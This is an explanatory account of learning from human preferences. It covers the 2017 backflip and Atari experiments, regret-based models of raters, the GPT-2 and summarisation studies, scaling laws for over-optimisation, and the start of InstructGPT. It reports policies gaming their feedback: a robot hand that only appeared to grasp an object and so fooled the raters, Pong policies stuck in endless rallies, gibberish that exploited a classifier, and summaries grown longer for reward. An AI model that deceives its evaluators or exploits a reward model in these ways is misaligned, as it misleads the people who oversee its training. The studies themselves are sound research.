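Training adjusts the predicted rewards to lower the loss. Without the allowance, the size of the adjustment to the gap between the two sums is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater did not choose. An answer of "first clip" widens the gap in proportion to 0.12, and an answer of "second clip" narrows it in proportion to 0.88, so the surprising answer has about seven times the effect. The allowance matters most when the two sums are far apart. If they were 10 and 0, a mistaken answer would produce a loss of 10 without the allowance, but with it no single answer can produce a loss of more than 3.

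The rater judges whole clips and never says which step was good. From many comparisons, the reward model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of step that appear more often in the preferred clips. The comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, because adding 5 to every step's reward would raise both clips' totals equally and leave every prediction unchanged. The researchers therefore shifted the rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed spread. This was harmless in their experiments but is less safe in tasks that can end early.

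### Robots and Atari games

The first tests used eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks included making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant" travel to the right, and keeping a pendulum upright. Each task came with a reward function, which the researchers hid from the policies trained on human answers and used to measure the results. For comparison, they trained some policies directly on this reward and others on synthetic answers from a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward.

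With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, although training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward whatever usually comes before success, which gives a policy earlier guidance.

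On the ant task, human answers led to clearly better performance than synthetic ones. Raters had instructions to look first for a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The raters were following a rule, so some of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

Seven Atari games were harder. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen and collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough to match or come close to training on the real score. In Seaquest and Qbert, training on synthetic answers reached nearly the same performance, but more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never did. Human answers were often about as useful as a synthetic set 40 per cent smaller. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers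 never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to make sense of in that game. In DeepMind's own account, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the method "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout.

Human judgement did best in Enduro, a racing game where the player must overtake other cars. A policy that steers at random almost never overtakes, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. Raters favoured clips in which the car was gaining on the one ahead, and the policy trained on their answers beat the same type of algorithm trained on the score. It did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm trained on the score.

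These comparisons rest on little data. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, whereas the others are averages of three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short.

The method is meant for tasks with no reward function, and the backflip was the main demonstration. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip and judged the result "a lot less elegant". The half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. A policy in the driving game Enduro learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes of scenery disrupted this. The researchers gave all the feedback for these three behaviours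 themselves, so the evidence that non-experts can teach a policy comes from the standard tasks, where contractors followed written rules about what counted as good.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 for five hours of human rating at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already similar, they expected little benefit from reducing the number of comparisons much further.

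### What happened when the questions stopped

The researchers tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and training with synthetic answers. The method failed most seriously when they collected every comparison at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

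Leike and colleagues explain that this happens because the policy, as it improves, reaches situations that appear in none of the early clips. The reward model's estimates for some of these situations are too high, and reinforcement learning steers the policy towards them. DAgger had dealt with a similar problem in copying by collecting the expert's answers for situations that the learner itself had reached. More careful raters could not have prevented the endless rallies, because the program that compared the clips never made a mistake. Its answers just didn't cover the behaviour that the policy reached later. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training, and this is the sense in which the method has a human in the loop.

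On some tasks, showing raters the pairs on which the reward models disagreed worked worse than choosing pairs at random. For the same number of comparisons, single frames worked much less well than clips. Raters needed a moment to understand the scene in even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest clip length at which raters spent most of their effort watching rather than working out what was happening.

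They also compared this method with scoring, by training the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the exact numbers were hard to fit. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. If anything, the test favoured scores, because it used exact ones, and the researchers had found people's scores much less consistent than their comparisons.

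### The hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI describes a different failure, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand appeared to be holding it. Raters took this for a grasp and preferred those clips. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

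In Pong, the reward model was wrong about behaviour the raters had not judged, but here the raters misjudged what they saw and the reward model learned their judgement accurately. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. The white lines worked because somebody noticed that the raters were being misled and identified what information they lacked. This is harder to do when the behaviour is a long piece of text.

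### Do people add up rewards?

The 2017 method scores each clip for the Bradley-Terry formula by adding up the rewards inside it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge clips differently. (Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, a co-author, had earlier designed TAMER.) Their example is a vehicle that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the formula predicts that raters will be split evenly, but almost anybody would prefer the clip in which the vehicle gets closer.

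They propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, a quantity called regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$$

Each term is the advantage from COACH with its sign reversed. The stars mean that V and Q, the expected total rewards before and after choosing an action, now refer to the best policy instead of the current one. A clip has a regret of 0 if every action in it is the best available. Each step away from the destination wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the clip with two such steps has a regret of 4. Putting the difference in regret into the same formula gives a 98 per cent chance that the rater prefers the vehicle heading the right way.

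The two measures also differ when luck affects the outcome. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the summed reward is high, but the regret is high too, because buying the ticket was a poor decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

To test whether summed reward or regret better fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and every move cost a small amount. The players then compared pairs of three-move clips. After removing careless participants, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well. Always predicting 50 per cent gives an average loss of 0.69, compared with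 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 50, 54 and 57 per cent.

With about 180 comparisons or more, both measures always led to near-perfect driving, but with about 90 or fewer, regret did so more often than summed reward. The researchers had first collected an extra batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward method, which had done worse than random driving without them. But the game was small, and the players had learned its exact rewards beforehand, whereas people rating a chatbot or a backflip have no list of exact rewards to learn.

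A small robot study also suggests that people don't judge clips by summed reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared simulated clips with the total reward of each clip displayed above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the other robot looked clumsy or took a roundabout route. This doesn't show that people judge by regret instead. Researchers who generate artificial human answers have begun to take such findings into account. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates them using a measure that includes the value of a clip's final position, rather than summed reward.

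The raters in 2017 received the instruction "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For a robot arm reaching for a dot, they were also told that being near the dot for a while and then far away was worse than staying at a medium distance throughout. Both instructions push raters towards adding up what they see. Even so, raters judging clips of Enduro gave credit for closing in on a car that had not yet been overtaken.

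### What the rater knows and believes

The regret model assumes that the rater knows what the best behaviour would be. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) objects that this is doubtful in the cases where people most want a machine's help. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a treasure to its right. A rater who wrongly believes that the left edge of the map leads round to the right edge will prefer to see the robot go left. An algorithm that assumes regret and is given the correct map can only account for this choice by inferring a reward somewhere on the left, so it treats the rater's false belief as a goal.

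They propose adding to the summed reward the rater's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The computer fits both r and V to the choices, then keeps r as the goal and ignores V. For example, a chess player might choose clips in which the opponent loses a queen. V would account for the value of that position, and r would still reward only the win. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, r then expresses the rater's true goal. If a rater only adds up rewards, V comes out as zero and r is the same as it would be without V.

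Their experiment used two simulated raters with the same goal but different beliefs about the map, and the method found the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons for good accuracy on a five-by-five grid, a large number for so small a problem, though it learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same place. They did not test the method on human choices. They cite the 2017 experiments as a sign that raters look ahead, because the learned rewards were high for behaviour that usually precedes success. But Christiano and colleagues observed this in policies trained on synthetic answers, which came from a program that counted only the reward inside each clip, so the Enduro raters are better evidence that people look ahead.

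Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also doubt that raters know the best policy. In their version, the rater estimates how the policy shown would continue after the clip ends. Knox himself has moved in this direction. He co-wrote *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether people's choices depend on how capable they believe the machine to be. Some participants first watched a self-driving car handle traffic well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw no video. All then compared fast drives with cautious ones. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who saw no video.

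A rater's belief about how well a robot controls its actions can affect safety. In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues trained a policy that acted at random a fixed share of the time. When that share was 30 or 50 per cent, a simulated rater who assumed perfect control taught the policy to walk along the cliff edge, and it often fell off. A rater who correctly accounted for the random actions got better results. But at 10 per cent, the rater who assumed perfect control did best.

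Another response is to change how raters judge clips instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught one group to judge clips of the delivery game by summed reward and another to judge them by regret. Both groups' choices moved towards the measure they had learned, but only training in regret led to better learned rewards. When participants moved on to a different game, only the summed-reward group kept using its measure, perhaps because working out regret in a new setting was too tiring. How people judge clips therefore depends partly on what researchers tell them, and this must have been true in 2017 as well.

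### Why the method works anyway, and what this means for language models

If people don't add up rewards, the success of the 2017 method needs explaining. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when raters judge by regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward, the network learns each action's advantage, meaning its value relative to the best action's. The algorithm then treats that advantage as a reward. This does surprisingly little harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others have negative advantages, so the best policy stays the same. That policy is even easier to learn, because each action's immediate reward already reflects its later consequences.

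Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, which is a problem when the policy can affect how long a task lasts. If the learned rewards are slightly too high, so that driving round the block earns a little reward on every lap, the best policy is to circle for ever and never arrive. If they are so low that every lap earns a negative reward, the best policy is to end the task, even one that ought to continue. The 2017 experiments removed early endings from every task. The researchers said they did this because an ending, such as a robot's fall, would give the policy a hint about the goal, but the change also prevented the level of the rewards from affecting when a task ended.

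Language model training usually treats a whole answer as one action, so each "clip" is a single step long. The reward model's score for an answer can then be interpreted as either a reward or an advantage. The training code is the same either way, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that single-step training largely removes the difference between the two.

The two readings call for different training when the task is a conversation. Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen and the chatbot asks which blood-pressure tablets the patient takes. This reply gives the patient no information, but it makes a good answer possible on the next turn. If the reward model's number is a reward, training should also add up the rewards of later turns, but ChatGPT and similar systems were trained as if later turns didn't count. Knox and colleagues call this an unexplained decision. If the number is an advantage,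 the rater has already taken later turns into account, and ignoring them in training is correct. The choice of reading will matter more for systems that train on long conversations or on tasks with many steps.

Some researchers have built regret into the training itself. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) replaces the advantage in the formula with the log of the probability the policy gives an action. This is mathematically justified when training also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. Comparisons can then train the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied a regret-based method to small language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model picks the better of two answers, their 1.7-billion-parameter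 model won 36.6 per cent of comparisons after adjustment for length. The same model won 23.9 per cent when trained with DPO, a widely used method that also learns directly from comparisons. With KTO, which learns from separate labels of good and bad answers and does not use regret, it won 34.7 per cent, and KTO beat the regret-based method on another test, Arena-Hard. The results show that the method can be useful, but they are not evidence of how people judge answers, because the training comparisons were synthetic.

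## From simulated robots to written text, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, three of the OpenAI researchers behind the backflip experiment helped apply the same method to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) replaced the video clips with short passages of text and the simulated robot with a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The researchers chose language because people often use it to express complicated wishes and values, which simulated robots and video games hardly involve.

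### Four tasks, and a summariser that copied

Two of the tasks concerned style. The model received 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24. Raters saw four continuations and picked the happiest in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The remaining tasks were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Offering four options made better use of the time a rater spent reading the original text. The 2017 formula extends easily to four options. The predicted chance that a rater picks an option is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths.

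Training a model to write in a particular style took only about 5,000 judgements. Raters then preferred the trained model to the original in 88 per cent of cases for happy text and 86 per cent for descriptive text, and 20,000 judgements gave about the same result. In 77 per cent of cases, raters also preferred its happy continuations to those of a model trained using an automatic classifier of product reviews.

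For summaries, the researchers collected up to 60,000 judgements. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases for Reddit and 84 per cent for news, but the model mostly copied from the source, copying whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time for news. Its copying was selective: 28 per cent of its Reddit summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2 per cent did so when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "hey". Even so, raters slightly preferred summaries made by a fixed rule that took the first three sentences to those written by the model.

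The raters had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found that the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. In either case, the reward model learned the raters' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. On choices among four options, where guessing would give 25 per cent agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time but with the raters only about 40 per cent.

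In an earlier version of the experiment, raters scored the model's output from 1 to 10. Even good raters often used the scale differently from one another, and scores drifted during training as raters got used to the model's changing output. Participants in the dog-training experiment had likewise judged a step against the dog's earlier walks.

### The KL penalty

A reward model learns from a tiny sample of possible texts and can be badly wrong about the rest. To show this, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to maximize the review classifier's score, with no other constraint. It wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent likely to be positive.

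Their main experiments therefore subtracted a KL penalty from the score, an idea they took from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward becomes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, and π_start(y|x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The logarithm of the ratio of π to π_start is zero if both models are equally likely to write the answer, and it grows as the new model favours the answer more than the old one. Its average over the new model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, in units called nats. The coefficient β sets how strongly this movement is penalised.

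Suppose β is 0.02. One answer scores 1.8 and has a log-ratio of 50, and another scores 1.5 and has a log-ratio of 20. The penalties are 1.0 and 0.4, which leave rewards of 0.8 and 1.1, so the second answer gets the higher reward despite its lower score. If β were below 0.01, the first answer would get the higher reward. A log-ratio of 50 means that the answer has become e⁵⁰ times as likely, which in an answer of 50 tokens takes an average increase of only 2.7 times per token.

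The policy with the highest average reward under this formula has an exact form:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It changes how likely each of the starting model's answers is. An answer that the starting model could never write stays impossible, however high its score. Among the other answers, small differences in score can change the probabilities greatly. With β at 0.02, if one answer scores 0.1 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's becomes about 150 times what it was in the starting model.

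The penalty also discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. In the style tasks, raters judged only how happy or descriptive the text was, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. Runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so for these tasks the program raised β when the model moved too far away and lowered it when the model stayed too close.

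While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then favoured the text that raters liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with the penalty reversed too, the model went on writing natural English. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a run, much as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

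### Closer work with raters

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the Reddit task in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with better judgements and larger models, of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Scale AI, a contractor, had handled quality control in the 2019 project. This time the researchers made many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. They paid raters by the hour and trained them on examples, some with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Before seeing a post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

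On a subset of comparisons between two summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent agreement here, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

The final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43 per cent. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, it was about 70 per cent, or 65 per cent after correcting for its longer summaries.

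Beating the human references is a weaker result than it seems, because each reference was the summary that a Reddit user had added to their own post, and users took varying amounts of care. One of Ziegler and colleagues' examples reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Stiennon and colleagues removed very short and profane references, but the rest were still casual writing. They also could not afford to collect a set of careful demonstrations as expensive as their comparisons, so the result doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of raters' time than writing good ones.

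The transfer to news is stronger evidence that the model had learned something general. Without any training on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A model of the same size trained only to imitate Reddit summaries scored 4.41, and one trained on the news references scored 5.4. The references scored 5.54 and were nearly twice as long as the feedback model's summaries.

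As in 2019, however, the first three sentences of the article scored highest, at 6.23. This time the researchers looked into why, using a sample of 143 articles. In 20 of them, raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points above the reference summary. In 13 of these cases the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information not in the article. The references came from "highlights" on the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The raters' judgments were reasonable, and the references were a poor standard.

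### Over-optimisation

Even a good reward model has biases that a policy can exploit. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version about three-quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. A policy trained against this model can therefore gain some reward by writing longer summaries.

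To find out how far training could go, the researchers trained several policies against one reward model with different KL penalties. A coefficient of 0.10 kept the policy within 3.8 nats of the start, 0.05 let it move 19 nats, and the most extreme policy moved about 250. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the references. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further improvement while the raters' opinion fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This problem, called over-optimisation, also affects ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked earlier and lower when the researchers optimised for ROUGE instead of their reward models.

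Mapping this curve in detail would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models and measured the gold score along the way.

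They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the start, the gold scores fit these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The values of a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a describes the early improvement and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors lower the true score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting quality at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best result comes at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain is gone by 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^{a/b−1} and bends down more gradually. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so policies could safely move further.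 The researchers devised the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a reward model's scores can be wrong. If the scores are the truth plus random noise, choosing the highest-scoring answer partly means choosing one whose score is too high by luck. Under ordinary assumptions about the noise, true quality then improves less than the score does, but it never falls. Quality falls when the policy produces text unlike anything in the comparisons, because the features that marked good text there no longer do. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but at some point extra length stops helping. The endless rallies in Pong were a failure of this second kind.

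Although widely used, the KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model in these reinforcement learning runs. It had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward model without making that model more accurate. Their experiment also leaves out mistakes by the raters, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues give the robot hand that only seemed to grasp as an example of what their curves don't capture.

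Later work has mostly extended these formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies the same problem as the 2022 paper, but in methods such as DPO that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices as the standard of quality and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

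Gao and colleagues also calculated that dividing the same distance into k rounds of feedback, each with a new reward model, should add b·d·log k to the true score, at least up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

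The 2022 formulas also left open how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. At first, the gain rises with √K, as in the earlier work. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the limit very slowly: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40 per cent.

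Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label the comparisons in their experiments. When the labels contained no noise, √(log M) accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. It fitted far better than M or √M, but log M fitted nearly as well. For the smallest reward model with noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better, so the exact shape of the relationship remains uncertain. They tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised version of reinforcement learning, but did not use human raters or train a policy.

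### Robots and text compared

The algorithm changed little between the backflip and the Reddit summaries, but the conditions for using it changed a great deal.

| | Simulated robot, 2017 | Physical robot | Summariser, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | A series of joint movements | A series of joint movements by real motors | One summary of up to 48 tokens |
| End of the episode | A time limit | A time limit, a success or a person stepping in | A token that marks the end of the answer |
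| Trying again | Restart the simulator | Put the objects back | Enter the same post again |
| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | Possibly a broken cup or gripper | Computing time |
| Starting policy | Random movements | Random movements or copied demonstrations | A pretrained model that already writes summaries |

Stiennon and colleagues used a million episodes in each reinforcement learning run. At ten seconds an attempt, a single physical robot would need almost four months to complete that many, even with no time spent resetting objects between attempts. The larger text model took about 320 days of graphics processor time, or about 28 seconds per summary including the learning, but many processors can share that work.

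The method needs a capable starting policy. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. A rater comparing two random strings would have no reason to prefer either, whereas one random robot movement can be closer to a hop than another. Pretraining gives the policy grammar and a good deal of knowledge, so raters only have to judge which of several readable answers is best.

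Because the task ends after one scored answer, a summariser receives its score only once, however long it writes. This also means that the overall level of the learned rewards, a possible source of trouble in 2017, no longer matters.

Although text made practice easier for the machine, people take much longer to judge text than video clips. In 2017, a rater needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of rater time for their 65,000 text comparisons, or at least about two minutes each.

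### Why batches were enough

In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues had raters judge the policy's latest output during training, and retrained the reward model 19 times. They also tried collecting all the judgements beforehand, using the original model's output. This worked equally well for the style tasks. For Reddit summaries, raters preferred the policy trained online in about two-thirds of cases, though results varied widely between runs.

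The online system was hard to operate. A bug in any part stopped everything, and by the time the contractor identified a careless rater, some of that person's answers could already be in the training data. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgements in batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. After each batch, they trained a reward model on all the comparisons so far, trained new policies against it and sent some of those policies' summaries to raters in the next batch. The first reward model learned from about 11,000 comparisons and the last from about 65,000.

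This procedure differed somewhat from the one that had failed in 2017, when the researchers collected every comparison at the start. In the final 2020 dataset, nearly a quarter of the comparisons included at least one summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. The reward model's training data therefore included some of the behaviour that reinforcement learning produces, although not behaviour from the latest policy.

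Long gaps between batches probably did less harm than they would have in Pong, for two reasons. The summariser began close to where it finished, and the KL penalty kept it there, whereas the Pong player began with random movements and had to change a lot. The reward model was also a pretrained language model, so it didn't have to learn what words meant from the comparisons. No experiment separated these explanations. But the policy that moved 250 nats failed much as the Pong player had, which suggests batches are enough only while the policy stays near the text that raters have judged.

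### One theory for every kind of feedback

Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons had each developed their own algorithms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that all of them are choices. Whatever a person does, they could have done something else, and the choice is evidence of what they want. If C is the set of options and r the reward the person has in mind, the probability of choosing option c is

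$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\lambda\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\lambda\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The function ψ translates an option into robot behaviour, and λ describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At λ = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very large values they almost always choose the best option.

When the options are two clips and λ = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown. For a correction, they are all the pushes the person could have given the arm, and ψ spreads the chosen push smoothly over the rest of the planned path. Praise and punishment also fit if punishment means that the person would have preferred the behaviour they had expected.

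Even being switched off can teach a robot about what its owner wants. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup towards the edge of a table, and its owner can press the off switch or do nothing. The robot considers two rewards equally likely, and stopping is worth 0 under both. Under the first, the owner only wants the cup moved, so continuing is worth 2. Under the second, the owner wants the cup intact, so continuing is worth −2. With λ = 1, the owner would press the switch with probability 0.12 under the first reward and 0.88 under the second. If the owner presses it, the robot should raise its belief in the second reward from 50 to 88 per cent, and handle cups differently once it is running again.

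Every kind of feedback gives a probability in the same form, so a robot can combine several kinds by multiplying their probabilities, if the choices are independent once the reward is fixed. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine adjustments. Stiennon and colleagues used the same order for text, first training a model to imitate human-written summaries and then using comparisons.

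The main objection to the formula is that it allows only for random errors, but people err systematically. It assumes that the best option is always the most likely choice and that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Suppose raters pick a copied summary over a better paraphrase 80 per cent of the time because copied sentences are easier to check. With λ = 1, the formula fits these choices only if the copy's reward is 1.39 higher than the paraphrase's. Collecting more comparisons would average out random errors, but it would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

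A wrong assumption about which options a person has causes similar problems. Someone who is clumsy with a joystick may be unable to demonstrate the path they want, and an algorithm that assumes every path was available will interpret the clumsiness as a preference. Researchers can build an error into the formula, as some of the work on raters' beliefs does, but only if they know about it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

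## How InstructGPT and ChatGPT were trained, 2022

After building a summariser in 2020, OpenAI extended the same method from that single task to whatever its customers typed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a pretrained language model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. Because GPT-3 only continues text, customers often had to phrase a request as the opening of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that would carry out a plain instruction. They trained this model, InstructGPT, in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

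### Where the instructions came from

Training required many instructions, but GPT-3's customers seldom sent any, so the raters wrote the first prompts themselves. They made up tasks of any kind, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and based other prompts on uses that companies had described when applying for API access. In early 2021, OpenAI released a first model trained on this material. People who tried it in the Playground, a web page for testing models, supplied most of the later prompts. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. The researchers took at most about 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered out personal information.

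Nearly 46 per cent of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12 per cent and brainstorming 11 per cent. Summarising, the only task in the 2020 project, made up just 4 per cent. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
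| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Stage one: copying written answers

In the first stage, GPT-3 learned to copy answers that raters had written. The 13,000 demonstrations were somewhat less varied than their number implies, because when a rater wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several training items from it by hiding a different answer each time. Most demonstrations were also short. The median answer was 18 tokens, or roughly a dozen words, for prompts that raters had written, and 39 tokens for customers' prompts.

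The model went through the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it became worse at predicting demonstrations it hadn't seen, which is normally a sign to stop. But raters liked its answers better with more passes, so writing an answer that raters like is evidently different from predicting the exact words a rater would write. The researchers chose the final version by its score from the reward model, which they had found predicted human preferences better.

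### Stage two: a reward model trained on rankings

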